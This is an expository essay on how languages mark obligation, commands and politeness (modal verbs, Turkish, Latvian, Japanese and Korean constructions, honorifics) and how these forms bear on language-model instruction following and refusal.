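# Obligation and Politeness Across Languages and Their Effect on Language Model Compliance

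## What makes an instruction a command, a request or a prohibition?

All languages have ways to tell people what to do, but these vary considerably. English relies largely on modal verbs such as "must" and "should". Other languages express the same meaning through verb endings, verb moods or fixed conditional phrases, and some, including Japanese and Korean, mark respect for the listener in their grammar. These differences now matter in practice because people use ordinary language to instruct language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone writes to a chatbot in Korean, the model may not give Korean command and request forms the same weight a Korean reader would.

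In English, a clerk who wants a signature can use an imperative ("Sign the form"), a statement with a modal verb ("You must sign the form") or a question ("Could you sign the form?"). A notice on the wall might use a statement with "is to" ("The form is to be signed"), and the form itself may carry only a fragment ("Signature: required"). The grammar doesn't settle how binding the instruction is. "Could you sign the form?" leaves little room for refusal when a judge says it. "You must sign the form" may be only friendly advice from a neighbour who knows that the office closes early. The grammar, the act the speaker performs with the words and the strength of any resulting obligation can each change while the other two stay the same.

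A directive is any utterance meant to get the addressee to do or not do something, whatever its grammatical form. All five sentences are directives, but only "Sign the form" is an imperative, a verb form or sentence type that speakers use mainly for commands. "Could you sign the form?" is an indirect request because it is literally a question about ability. The prohibitive is the construction a language uses for negative commands, as in "Don't sign".

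### What the words mean and what the speaker does

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that speakers use to do something, such as promise, bet or order, rather than to describe something. Philosophers call these speech acts, and they call the kind of act a speaker performs with given words the illocutionary force of the utterance. Austin showed that the words "shut it" can be used to perform different acts. "Shut it, do" amounts to an order, "Shut it, if you like" to permission, and "Shut it if you dare" to a dare, while "You must shut it" can be an order or advice. Hearers work out which act is meant from tone of voice, gesture, adverbs and above all the circumstances, including who is speaking. In Austin's example, a hearer explains that, given who was speaking, the words had to be an order and not a request. Speakers can remove most of the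 doubt by using an explicit performative, which names the act, as in "I order you to shut it".

A typed prompt has no tone of voice or gesture, so a language model has less evidence than Austin's hearer did. It has only the words, the punctuation and the rest of the conversation.

The usual account separates an utterance's content from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share a content but differ in force. A single sentence with one content, such as "You'll be more punctual in the future", can also be a prediction, a command or a threat.

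John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* defines directives as attempts by the speaker to get the hearer to do something, ranging from very modest (inviting, suggesting) to fierce (insisting). A request and a command have the same point but differ in force. If a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is probably an order, but if the private asks the general, it is a suggestion or a request. The authority to give an order need not come from an institution, since a robber with a gun can order people to raise their hands. Searle also counted questions as directives, because the asker is trying to get the hearer to answer. Under his definition, a count of the directives people type into chatbots would include their questions.

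Searle disliked that the word "force" suggests a single scale from weak to strong. Instructions vary on several scales, including how hard the speaker pushes and the speaker's standing, and an instruction can be high on one and low on another. For example, a general's suggestion to clean a room is more likely to be followed than a private's insistence.

Grammar books associate the imperative with commanding, but the form does not itself create an obligation. In *Imperatives*, Condoravdi and Lauer list its uses, which include commands ("Stand at attention!"), warnings ("Don't touch the hot plate!"), requests, pleas, advice, wishes ("Get well soon!") and offers ("Have a cookie"). Nobody is obliged to get well or eat the cookie. If the imperative created obligations by linguistic convention, it would do so every time. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore attribute the obligation to the situation.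 On their account, an order is an attempt to get someone to act, made by a speaker whose attempts the addressee has a duty to satisfy. This seems right, and it implies that the verb form alone cannot show whether an instruction is binding, in English or any other language.

### How binding is it?

Deontic modality is the expression of obligation, permission and prohibition. The traditional English examples are "You must open the door" and "You may open the door". Van linden and Verstraete (2011), in *Revisiting deontic modality and related categories*, argue that this tradition, which grew out of the study of modal verbs, conflates judging an action highly desirable with directing someone to do it. A speaker who says "It is essential that we protect wildlife habitats" expresses such a judgement without directing anyone to act. The hearer may take it as a hint, but the speaker can add without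 contradiction that it was not an order. People also write this way to chatbots, as in "It is important that the answer is short", which literally expresses an opinion.

Obligation strength is how binding a directive is, from advice ("should") to requirement ("must"). Vander Klok and Hohaus illustrate the difference with a washroom sign: employees must wash their hands, and non-employees really ought to. Kaufmann (2026) similarly notes that replacing "ought" with "have to" strengthens a sentence into an obligation. English has a separate word for the weaker notion. Iatridou and von Fintel report in *How to say "ought" in foreign* that French, Spanish, Greek, Hungarian and several other languages instead express it by adding the marking they use for unreal conditions to a verb of necessity.

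In English, the difference between "should" and "must" shows when the speaker predicts that the listener won't comply. In *Two Puzzles About Deontic Necessity*, Ninan (2005) imagines a mother speaking to her stubborn son. She can say "You should go to confession, but you're not going to." She cannot comfortably say "You must go to confession, but you're not going to", even though both halves could be true, since people often fail to do what they must. Ninan's preferred explanation is that a plain "must" sentence has the force of an imperative. On this view, the speaker is trying to get somebody to act, and it makes little sense to try while announcing that the attempt will fail.

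Engineers dealt with the same vagueness by defining their terms. Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* fixed the meaning of capitalised words in the documents that define how the internet works. Under these definitions, which Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* reproduces, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows readers to ignore an item for valid reasons if they have understood and weighed the consequences. Bradner notes that the force of these words also depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. A capitalised MUST in an instruction to a chatbot has no agreed definition unless the writer supplies one.

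### Giving an order and reporting a rule

A guard who says "You must leave" creates an obligation, while a hotel guest who tells a friend "You must leave by noon, the rules say" only reports the hotel's rules. If the guest has misread them, the friend can stay. The guest may also not care whether the friend leaves, which is a problem for Ninan's claim about "must" if we read the claim strictly.

In *Performative uses and the temporal interpretation of modals*, Sven Lauer observed that English expressions differ in how well they suit imposing an obligation or reporting one. A parent can impose a curfew with "You have to be home by 7pm" or "You must be home by 7pm", but "You are obligated to be home by 7pm" sounds like a report of an existing curfew. This difference is puzzling if the sentences mean the same thing, and Lauer proposes that timing explains it. "You are obligated" describes a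 state, and a present-tense sentence about a state is true only if the state holds the whole time the speaker is talking. An obligation created by the utterance cannot begin until the utterance is over, so the sentence would be false while the parent was saying it. With "must", Lauer suggests, the parent instead makes a preference public, much as with "I want you to be home by 7pm", and a public preference is enough to create an obligation when the speaker has authority.

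The boundary is not always clear. Lauer concedes that "You are now allowed to enter the building" seems to grant permission rather than just report it, although it has the same grammar as the reporting forms.

The distinction between reporting a rule and telling someone what to do matters when businesses write instructions for chatbots. "Customers must request refunds within 30 days" reports a rule about customers. The business presumably also wants the chatbot to refuse late requests, but the chatbot has to infer that instruction.

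### How a chat model comes to follow instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting system continues text and has not been trained to obey instructions. Given "Sign the form", it may well produce "and return it to the address below", because such text tends to continue that way.

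Developers then train the network on example instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers the prompt instead of continuing it. Next, people, or other models working from written guidelines, compare several responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The same methods teach the model to refuse, or decline a task. Developers include harmful requests and favour responses that turn them down, and they add harmless requests that merely sound alarming so that the model does not refuse those too. How a model treats "could you" is largely a by-product of the examples, and nobody needs to write a rule that an imperative is binding and a question is not.

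A directive to a language model gets much of its authority from its position in the conversation, which special markers in the input show. The developer sets limits during training, and a business that builds on the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers generally train models to follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict, and the developer's own limits over both. A politely worded line in the system prompt is therefore supposed to override a blunt command from the user. Condoravdi and Lauer point out that when one speaker says "Stay inside all day!" and later "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!", hearers treat the later imperative as a revision of the earlier one. But a user who contradicts the system prompt is a different speaker from the business that wrote it, and may have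 no right to revise it.

Most of this training is in English, mainly for practical reasons. English has by far the most text on the public web, which gives it the highest resource level (the amount of text available for training) of any language. The later stages could in principle use any language, but they need people to write examples, compare responses and decide what counts as harmful. The companies that established these methods were mostly American, and they worked and tested their models in English. Chinese developers are the major exception and use a lot of Chinese data. Repeating the work for each additional language costs money, and for refusals it also takes people who know the local slang and law. Developers instead rely on what a model learns in one language carrying over to others. This happens unevenly, so a model may mishandle a Swahili request because of Swahili grammar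 or simply because it has seen few Swahili requests.

### Two meanings of compliance

Researchers use "compliance" for both a desirable behavior and an undesirable one. Instruction following means carrying out a legitimate instruction, including its restrictions, such as answering in French, using fewer than a hundred words or not mentioning the price. Harmful compliance means giving real help with a request that the model should have refused.

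Behavior that counts as a failure in instruction following often counts as a success in refusal. Suppose a polite verb ending makes a model less likely to do what the user asks. That makes the model worse if the user wants a summary of a lease but safer if the user wants instructions for a nerve agent, though the ending might have the same effect on compliance in both cases. A model that treated every imperative as binding would do very well on a test of instruction following and disastrously on a test of refusal. Saying that a model "complies more" in Hindi than in English is therefore not very useful without knowing what the users were asking for.

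A model can fail to help without refusing. If it misreads a dangerous question in Yoruba and gives an unrelated answer, it has neither complied nor refused, and it might be more dangerous if its Yoruba were better.

### The forms that people actually use

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, examined how people phrase their prompts to ChatGPT. They took 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025 from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public through the share function of five chatbots. Two language models labelled the form of each prompt, and the researchers checked the labels and corrected any errors. Because the researchers followed Searle in counting questions as directives, only 23 of the 2023 prompts and 16 of the 2025 prompts were not directives, and these were mostly greetings and thanks.

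Put on a common base, as shares of all directives, the results are as follows.

| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | "Who wrote this song" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Explicit performative | "I ask you to translate the song." | 0% | 0% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question requesting a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
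| Fragment | "translate song" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material alone | song lyrics | 3.9% | 7.6% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few prompts combine a question with an imperative, such as "Answer in one word."

Imperatives were never a majority of the prompts, and their share fell by six percentage points, more than chance would easily produce in samples of this size if the prompts are treated as independent. It is less clear what the fall means. The coding scheme counts "translate song" as a fragment and "Translate the song." as an imperative, though both are commands, so some of the decline may come from people dropping articles. A larger share of the 2025 prompts also came from the middle of a conversation, where "Continue" or a pasted paragraph is enough. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that the change may reflect new users rather than new habits, since ChatGPT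 had many more users by 2025. They did not calculate how often independent annotators agreed. People may also share conversations that differ from the ones they keep private.

The zero in the third row is harder to dismiss. None of the 1,961 directives was an explicit performative, the form that Austin thought did most to rule out misunderstanding. People leave the model to infer the force of what they type, and increasingly the task as well. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that never named the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. The share of directives with politeness markers, including greetings and thanks as well as "please", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

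All of this evidence comes from English. ShareChat covers 101 languages, but Šekrst and Karlić caution against applying their figures to the other 100, and their scheme would not transfer without changes. It records politeness as present or absent, which works fairly well where politeness means adding "please". In Japanese or Korean, verb forms already mark a level of formality, so a coder would first have to decide which level counts as neutral.

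## How do languages express obligation without a verb like "must"?

A coding scheme made for English would work poorly for obligation as well as politeness, because many languages have no verb that corresponds to "must". Turkish speakers add a suffix to the main verb, Latvian speakers add a prefix, and Japanese speakers say something like "if I don't go, it won't do". The table shows "I must go", or its nearest equivalent, in seven languages that use constructions like these, and in Mandarin and English for comparison.

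| Language | Sentence | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Gitmeliyim. | go-must-I |
| Latvian | Man ir jāiet. | to.me is must-go |
| Malayalam | Ñaan pookaNam. | I go-must |
| Japanese | Ikanakereba naranai. | go-not-if become-not |
| Korean | Gaya handa. | go-only.if does |
| Hindi | Mujhe jaanaa hai. | to.me to.go is |
| Spanish | Hay que ir. | there.is that to.go |
| Mandarin | Wǒ bìxū qù. | I must go |
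| English | I must go. | |

The vowels of the Turkish suffix change to match the verb, so grammars write it *-mAlI*. The Korean pattern, *-eoya hada*, also changes with the verb, and literally means roughly "only if one goes will it do". Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, calls the Japanese and Korean patterns conditional evaluative constructions, because they attach an evaluation such as "good" or "won't do" to a condition. Japanese speakers also express permission this way, with *-te mo ii*, literally "even if you do it, it's good". Spanish speakers can use either *hay que* or *deber*, an ordinary verb for "must".

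### Who has to act

Turkish verb endings identify the person with the obligation, so *gitmeliyim* is "I must go" and *gitmelisin* is "you must go". Verbs in Malayalam, a Dravidian language of southern India, have no such endings, so the pronoun identifies the person, and its case can change the meaning. *Ñaan pookaNam*, with "I" in its subject form, means "I must go". *Enikku pookaNam* has the pronoun in the dative, the case for recipients (roughly "to me"), and usually means "I want to go". The suffix in *pookaNam* descends from *veeNam*, "is needed" or "is wanted", which helps explain both meanings.

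Latvian and Hindi normally mark the person who has to act with the dative. In Latvian, the thing acted on then takes the case of a subject. In *Man jālasa grāmata* ("I must read the book"), the word for "book" has the same form as in "The book is long". Lokmane notes in *Modal semantics and morphosyntax of the Latvian DEBITIVE* that the construction seems to resemble impersonal and passive sentences.

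Japanese and Korean speakers often leave the subject out. Larm (2018), in *Weak deontic necessity in Japanese*, translates *Tabenakereba naranai* as "(You) must eat", with "you" in brackets because no word in the Japanese sentence corresponds to it. In another conversation, it could mean "I must eat", because people work out the subject from the situation.

Spanish *hay que* cannot name the person who is obliged. When a parent says *Hay que recoger la mesa* ("The table needs clearing"), the children know from context who is supposed to clear it. Some statements of obligation describe how something ought to be and don't concern anyone in particular. One of Larm's examples uses the Japanese auxiliary *beki* ("should") to say that a kitchen knife should always be sharp, without specifying who should sharpen it.

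### Who wants it done

None of the nine sentences in the table identifies the source of the obligation. People who hear "You must hurry up now" may well assume the speaker is the source, but Lehmann (2012) points out in *Speech-act participants in modality* that the speaker can cancel this inference by adding that it was the hearer who wanted to be punctual.

The German modal verb *sollen* slightly narrows down who is imposing an obligation. *Linda soll den Mount Everest besteigen* means that someone other than Linda wants her to climb Mount Everest, but it doesn't specify who. This doesn't help a chatbot much, because its instructions may come from the developer, the business or the user, and *sollen* could refer to the wishes of any of them.

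The likely source also changes when a statement becomes a question. "Linda may go" normally gives the speaker's permission, while "May Linda go?" asks for the hearer's. Lehmann found the same shift in six languages, including Korean and Amharic, though he looked at only one modal form in each and chose the languages for convenience.

Hindi speakers can indicate that circumstances impose an obligation by using a verb whose basic meaning is "fall". For example, *mujhe jaanaa paRegaa* means roughly "I'll have to go, like it or not".

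### Separating "must" from "should"

The Hindi sentence in the table, *Mujhe jaanaa hai*, means "I have to go" or "I am to go", and often describes a plan or a need. Two other constructions combine the same infinitive, *jaanaa* ("to go"), with different verbs. *Mujhe jaanaa caahiye* means "I should go", and the version with "fall" is the most forceful of the three. Mandarin makes a simpler distinction, with *bìxū* for "must" and *yīnggāi* for "should", and neither word changes form.

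Japanese speakers also distinguish degrees of obligation. Larm classes *-nakereba naranai* as strong and *beki* as weak, with *hoo ga ii* ("had better") weaker still. A zoo might use *beki* for feeding all the animals before ten o'clock and *-nakereba naranai* for feeding the lions, where the staff have no leeway. But the strong form may not match English "must" exactly. Ihara, in *What -nakereba naranai should and must be*, translates a sentence containing it as "You should/must go". Kaufmann (2017) separates three hypotheses: that speakers now treat the whole phrase as a single unit, that its meaning still comes from its parts ("if not" plus "won't do"), and that it means the same as "must". The first could be true and the third false, so a dictionary entry that translates the phrase as "must" may be inaccurate even if speakers treat it as a unit.

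Turkish *-mAlI*, Malayalam *-aNam* and Korean *-eoya hada* are everyday forms that can mean either "must" or "should". Speakers who need to be firmer can choose another construction, such as Turkish *gitmek zorundayım* ("I am obliged to go").

Other languages make "should" out of "must". Spanish and Latvian do this by adding the marking for unreal conditions, as in Spanish *habría que ir* ("one should go") and Latvian *man būtu jāiet* ("I should go"). Javanese uses a suffix. Vander Klok and Hohaus (2020), in *Weak necessity without weak possibility*, show that it turns words for "must" into words for "should" but cannot attach to words for "may". However, according to *A square of necessities X-marking weak and strong necessity modals*, Portuguese *dever* and *ter que* can both take the marking for unreal conditions without becoming weaker.

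German *müssen*, Dutch *moeten* and Afrikaans *moet* share an origin with "must". Hohaus et al. (2024) report that the German verb appears to be strong, as in English, while the Dutch and Afrikaans verbs regularly also allow a weak reading. A Dutch instruction with *moeten* may therefore be a requirement or a recommendation, but a translator who notices the shared origin will probably write "must".

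### When context decides how strong it is

In some languages, a single modal can cover both "may" and "must". English speakers who hear "You may go" usually conclude that they don't have to, because the speaker could have said "must" and didn't. Nez Perce, a language of the north-western United States, has no stronger modal that speakers could use instead of the suffix *o'qa*. Deal (2011) argues in *Modals without scales* that *o'qa* basically means "may", but that hearers have no reason to infer "don't have to" from it. Speakers can therefore use it where English would need "must".

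Linguists have taken the opposite approach to some other languages. Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Guo (2023) explain in *A semantic universal for modality* that these accounts treat the modal as a claim about all the relevant possibilities and let context narrow down which ones are relevant. If only one possibility is left, "all" and "some" are equivalent, and the modal sounds weak. On either account, the modal has a fixed core meaning and the hearer works out its strength.

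The range differs between languages. Swedish *får* can express permission or obligation, so *Du får gå* can mean "You may go" or "You'll have to go". *Modal Force and its Realization across Languages* (Agha and Jeretič, 2026) compares it with *anga* in Kinande, a Bantu language, which can be as strong as "should" but never as strong as "must". Its other example, *ba'iji* in the Ecuadorian language Siona, expresses necessity in a plain statement but only possibility when negated. All of these modals, including the Nez Perce suffix, lose the stronger reading when the same clause contains a negation, which affects how people word prohibitions.

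Not every modal of this kind is relevant to instructions. The particle *k'a* in St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, can mean "must" or "maybe", but only for conclusions from evidence, as in "Maybe he's already gone". A modal verb in Washo, spoken around Lake Tahoe, leaves open both its strength and whether the sentence is about duty or likelihood. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues propose that any modal that can express a weak guess and a strong duty can also express a strong guess and a weak duty. This would rule out a word that meant only "might" for guesses and "must" for duties, and linguists have not found one. The paper's examples show that modals of variable strength exist in several unrelated language families, but not how common they are.

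### How common are obligation markers?

The linguist Heiko Narrog searched 200 languages from many families for grammaticalised markers of obligation, which are words or endings that have become a regular part of the grammar. According to *Narrog (2010, 2012) Deontic Necessity Typology*, an online transcription of Narrog's tables, 131 of the languages had at least one, and 156 had a marker of ability or possibility. The obligation markers were strong in 60 languages, weak in 62, neutral in 22 and indeterminate in 32. These figures total more than 131 because 44 languages had more than one type.

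Narrog argues that strong obligation markers are uncommon because expressing strong obligation is socially risky. Telling people what they must do threatens their face, the linguists' term for a person's wish to be respected and not interfered with. Speakers therefore prefer less direct wording, and wording that people avoid is presumably less likely to become fixed in the grammar.

The counts don't support this argument very well. Advice is less of an imposition than an order, so if politeness were keeping strong markers out of grammar, weak markers should be clearly more common. The difference is only two languages, and the neutral and indeterminate markers could widen or reverse it. The counts fit better with the broader claim that grammars mark possibility somewhat more often than obligation, which could have other causes.

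The Japanese evidence is better. *Narrog (2010): (Inter)subjectification in Modality and Mood*, another online file on the same work, gives figures for 115 uses of the full form *-nakereba naranai*. The subject was "I" or "we" in 52 of them, a third person in 63, and "you" in none. Shortened forms such as *-nakya*, which leave out the "won't do" part, had "you" as their subject in 13 of 52 uses. At that rate, the full form would have had "you" as its subject about 29 times.

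The full form seems to be uncommon with "you", and tact is a reasonable guess at the reason. But the shortened forms belong to casual conversation, where people constantly address one another, so part of the contrast may come from where each form is used. The full form is also grammatical with "you", as in Ihara's example, whose subject is *kimi* ("you"). Even so, translating every "You must" in an English manual with the full form and a word for "you" will probably produce Japanese that few people would write.

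### Commands on the verb, obligations beside it

Languages tend to express obligation with a separate verb, auxiliary or particle, but often express commands with an inflection, a change in the form of the verb itself. One historical explanation is that words for obligation gradually attach to the verb and may become markers of something else in the process. Rubinstein (2013), in *Pragmatics; Semantics; Typology*, a review of Narrog's later book, lists the shift from obligation to imperative among the documented changes.

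This is only a tendency, and the Turkish and Malayalam suffixes are exceptions. So is a suffix in Evenki, a language of Siberia. Van der Auwera and Ammann cite *surumechinin* ("must leave"), in which *-mechin* marks necessity and *-in* marks a third-person subject.

*The Morphological Imperative*, a chapter by van der Auwera, Lejeune and colleagues in the online World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies 548 languages by whether their verbs have a dedicated form for commanding "you". Of these, 426 (78%) have such a form and 122 do not. Among the 426, 292 have one form for commanding a single person and another for several people, 89 have one form for both, 43 have a form only for a single person and two have a form only for several. Narrog found an obligation marker of any sort in 66% of the 200 languages, a smaller share even though the atlas counts only verb forms. The samples and criteria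 differ too much for a closer comparison.

English is among the 122 languages with no special verb form for the imperative. It has an imperative sentence type, but the "go" in "Go!" is the same as in "you go". Dutch counts as having a special form, even though *zing* ("sing!") is also the form in "I sing", because only a match with a second-person form matters in the atlas's classification. In Nunggubuyu, an Australian language, the form usually used to tell someone to sit also means "You will sit".

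Latvian has a special verb form for "must go", but none for telling one person to go. Speakers use the ordinary present tense for that. Latvian is one of the two languages with a dedicated command form only for addressing several people.

Linguists disagree about whether that special form is a mood. Latvian grammars traditionally call it the debitive and list it with the indicative, imperative and conditional, and Lokmane also describes it as a mood. The main objection is that moods normally exclude one another, so a verb cannot be both imperative and conditional, whereas the debitive combines with the conditional in *man būtu jāiet* ("I should go") and with the form for hearsay in *man esot jāiet* ("I must go, they say"). In these sentences the auxiliary seems to mark the mood, while *jā-* marks only the obligation.

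Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hengeveld (2004) treats mood as a category of word form, separate from the meanings it can express, such as types of speech act. By that definition, a prefix on the verb is at least a reasonable candidate for a mood. The objection still seems stronger, since otherwise *man būtu jāiet* would be in two moods at once. For experimental design, it matters more that *Man ir jāiet* is a statement and can be false. A researcher who grouped the debitive with the imperative because both are called "moods" would mix reports of obligations with commands.

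### Grammar and attitudes to authority

According to Rubinstein, Narrog thinks that social and cultural background may explain why many languages lack grammatical markers of obligation. This suggestion is more careful than inferring national character from these patterns, such as concluding that Latvians take duty seriously because their language has a verb form for it, or that Spanish speakers are evasive about duty because they can leave out who has to act.

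The imperative figures show that such inferences can be badly wrong. In the atlas, English and Hungarian are the only European languages with no dedicated imperative, but that doesn't mean English speakers give fewer orders than Dutch speakers. Van der Auwera and colleagues link the gap in English to its general shortage of verb endings. Similarly, Larm, following Narrog, explains that standard Japanese took *beki* back from the written language during the Meiji period (1868–1912). People in Tokyo did not lack the concept of "should" before then.

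Australian English provides more direct evidence. *Parallel linguistic and sociocultural change modals and mores* classified obligations in recorded speech by their source. Speakers used "must" mostly for obligations from a hierarchical authority, "have to" for general circumstances, and "should" and "need to" for personal choice. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, "need to" spread rapidly. Talk of personal obligation also increased, but the spread of "need to" doesn't explain this, because the increase occurred with the other modals too. The kinds of obligation people talked about and the words they used changed independently over the same period. If that can happen within one country in forty years, comparing Latvian and Spanish grammar can't show much about Latvian and Spanish attitudes to authority.

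### Translating one rule and back

These differences matter in practice when a business translates its instructions. The English rule "Reports must be signed by the manager" is strong and doesn't identify who made it. The manager signs the reports, but the duty may fall on someone else. If the rule is sent to junior staff, they have to get a signature before they submit a report.

The table follows the rule into four languages and back, using the constructions described above.

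| Language | Translation | Back into English | Strength | Source | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Raporlar müdür tarafından imzalanmalı. | Reports should be signed by the manager. | May drop to "should" | Unstated | Same as the original |
| Latvian | Pārskati ir jāparaksta vadītājam. | The manager must sign the reports. | Same | Unstated | Duty now on the manager |
| Japanese | Hookokusho ni wa maneejaa ga shomei shinakereba naranai. | The manager must sign the reports. | About the same | Unstated | Duty now on the manager |
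| Spanish | Hay que firmar los informes. | We have to sign the reports. | Same | Unstated | Manager gone, reader possibly included |

The Turkish sentence is word for word "reports manager by sign-passive-must". It closely matches the English, but the suffix can mean either "must" or "should", so someone translating it back could reasonably choose "should". An official notice would probably use *imzalanmalıdır*, whose ending makes the sentence sound like a regulation but still doesn't indicate whose regulation it is.

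The Latvian sentence, literally "reports is must-sign to.manager", removes the vagueness about whose duty it is, because the dative puts the obligation on the manager. A junior employee could reasonably conclude that it's someone else's responsibility. The Japanese version, "as for reports, if the manager does not sign, it won't do", has much the same effect. The writer also has to choose between the plain ending *naranai* and the polite *narimasen*, a choice English doesn't require.

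The Spanish version changes the most. *Hay que firmar los informes* has no place for the manager, so it might lead a chatbot that prepares reports to accept anyone's signature. The "we" in the back-translation is a guess too, since "The reports have to be signed" would be just as accurate. A translator can restore the manager with *El gerente tiene que firmar los informes*, but this puts the duty on the manager, as in Latvian. In Turkish, *Müdür raporları imzalamak zorunda* restores the strength of the obligation, but it too puts the duty on the manager, and it sounds somewhat as if the manager would prefer not to sign.

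## How do languages build politeness into a request?

In the Japanese version of the rule about signed reports, the manager has the same duty whether the sentence ends in plain *naranai* or polite *narimasen*. The ending shows how the writer treats the reader, and almost every Japanese sentence needs a plain or polite ending.

### Face and the cost of asking

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) tries to explain why speakers of unrelated languages soften what they say in such similar ways. Its explanation is based on face, which it divides into two wants (Dimitrova-Galaczi, *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*). Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Anything that endangers either is a face-threatening act. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it claims time or effort that the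 hearer might have spent otherwise.

Someone who wants a colleague to read a draft has five options on this account, running from the riskiest for face to the safest:

- Ask baldly: "Read this."
- Use positive politeness, which appeals to closeness or approval: "You're good at this, have a look for me?"
- Use negative politeness, which leaves the hearer some room: "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly look at this?"
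- Hint: "I can't tell whether chapter three works." If the colleague ignores it, both can behave as if nobody had asked.
- Say nothing.

The weightier the request, the further down the list a speaker should go. Brown and Levinson calculate the weight by adding three values:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5, using invented values for illustration. Borrowing a pen from a friend at the next desk scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so "Give me a pen" is polite enough. Asking a department head the speaker has met twice to read a 300-page draft by Monday scores 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. The speaker would need to apologize, give a good reason and make it easy to decline, or might not ask at all.

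Adding the three values can give odd results. Borrowing a pen from the head of department comes to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, while asking the friend to spend the weekend on the draft comes to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the request for the pen should need more politeness. That is plausible for titles ("Professor, could I borrow a pen?") but not for apologies and excuses, which the friend surely deserves more. Different values would remove this particular result, but a single total still couldn't show which kind of politeness a speaker needs.

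Bergman and Kasper (1991), in *The Interlanguage of Apologizing*, note that people in different cultures rate distance, power and imposition differently and also differ in how much importance they attach to each. The formula therefore can't predict how Thai and American requests will differ until someone measures how Thais and Americans judge the same situation. Bergman and Kasper also repeat an older complaint that the theory is "paranoid". Under the theory, compliments and requests both threaten the hearer's negative face, yet people generally soften requests and strengthen compliments.

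### Polite words for "you"

Many languages have a separate pronoun for polite address. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* surveys 207 languages and finds no such distinction in 136. Another 49 have two levels, as in French *tu* and *vous*, and 15 have more. Marathi, an Indian language, has one level for family and close friends, another for people of higher status, and a third, *āpaṇ*, for priests, teachers and very formal occasions. In the remaining seven languages, speakers mostly avoid pronouns in polite address and use titles, kinship terms or other nouns. Japanese speakers do this too, so a polite Japanese request often contains no word for "you". The sample overrepresents European and Asian languages, in which these distinctions are common. In a more balanced subset, about three quarters of the languages had none.

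Languages that distinguish a familiar "you" from a formal one can have different rules for using them. A new son-in-law in France continues to call his wife's mother *vous*, while in Germany he switches to *du*. Two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*, but Russians can move between *ty* and *vy* during a conversation, and the switch has an effect. A translator who replaces every *Sie* with *vous* may therefore misjudge the relationship even though the grammar is correct.

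The history of these pronouns partly supports Brown and Levinson. French *vous* was a plural, and Spanish *usted* comes from a title meaning "Your Grace". Both began as ways to avoid referring directly to the addressee. But polite pronouns cluster in Europe and Asia and are largely absent from the Americas, Australia, New Guinea and most of Africa. Helmbrecht concludes that contact with prestigious neighbouring languages matters more than any general need for tact. Languages can also lose the distinction. APiCS's *Politeness distinctions in second-person pronouns*, a survey of pidgins and creoles, describes many French-, Spanish- and Portuguese-based creoles whose speakers dropped the *tu* form and kept the old plural for everyone, much as English speakers did with "you".

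Other languages mark politeness on the command itself. Speakers of Archi, in Dagestan, add *-su* to an imperative, with an effect like "please". Mansi, a language of western Siberia, has special command forms for older or especially respected people. Speakers also use these forms to address a spirit or a bear.

### Korean and Japanese honorifics

An honorific is a word or ending that marks respect for the addressee or for a person mentioned. Korean has honorifics for both. Its speech levels, a set of verb endings, show the speaker's relationship with the addressee. *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) lists six levels, two of which are falling out of use. The researchers needed the list because a bank's chat system has to recognise the same request at every level. The table shows one of their requests, "Create an account", at three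 levels.

| Level | Request | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* (formal) | Gyejwa gaeseolhae jusipsio. | account create give-respect-formal.command |
| *Haeyo* (polite) | Gyejwa gaeseolhae jwoyo. | account create give-polite |
| *Hae* (casual) | Gyejwa gaeseolhae jwo. | account create give |

The verb "give" presents the action as a favour to the speaker, and it appears at all three levels. Without it, the formal version becomes *Gyejwa gaeseolhasipsio*, which is just as respectful but sounds like an instruction. The endings therefore express deference, while "give" is largely what makes the sentence a request.

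The *-si-* in *jusipsio* is an honorific for the subject of the verb, which in a request is the addressee. In a statement, the subject and the listener can be different people. For example, *Abeonimkkeseo meonjeo gasyeotda* ("Father went first") honours the father, but its plain ending shows no special deference to the listener. Speakers often add *-si-* to the polite level as well, which turns *jwoyo* into the very common *juseyo*.

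Yoon and colleagues also combine the levels with different sentence types. A formal request can be a question (*hae jusigesseumnikka?*, "would you do it for me?"), and a casual one can be a statement of what the speaker wants. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *LoCar* that language models acting as in-car assistants often failed to keep to their assigned level.

Japanese also separates respect for the addressee from respect for the person the sentence is about. All four sentences below mean "The teacher will write it."

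| | Plain to the listener | Polite to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about the teacher | Sensei ga kaku. | Sensei ga kakimasu. |
| Respectful to the teacher | Sensei ga o-kaki ni naru. | Sensei ga o-kaki ni narimasu. |

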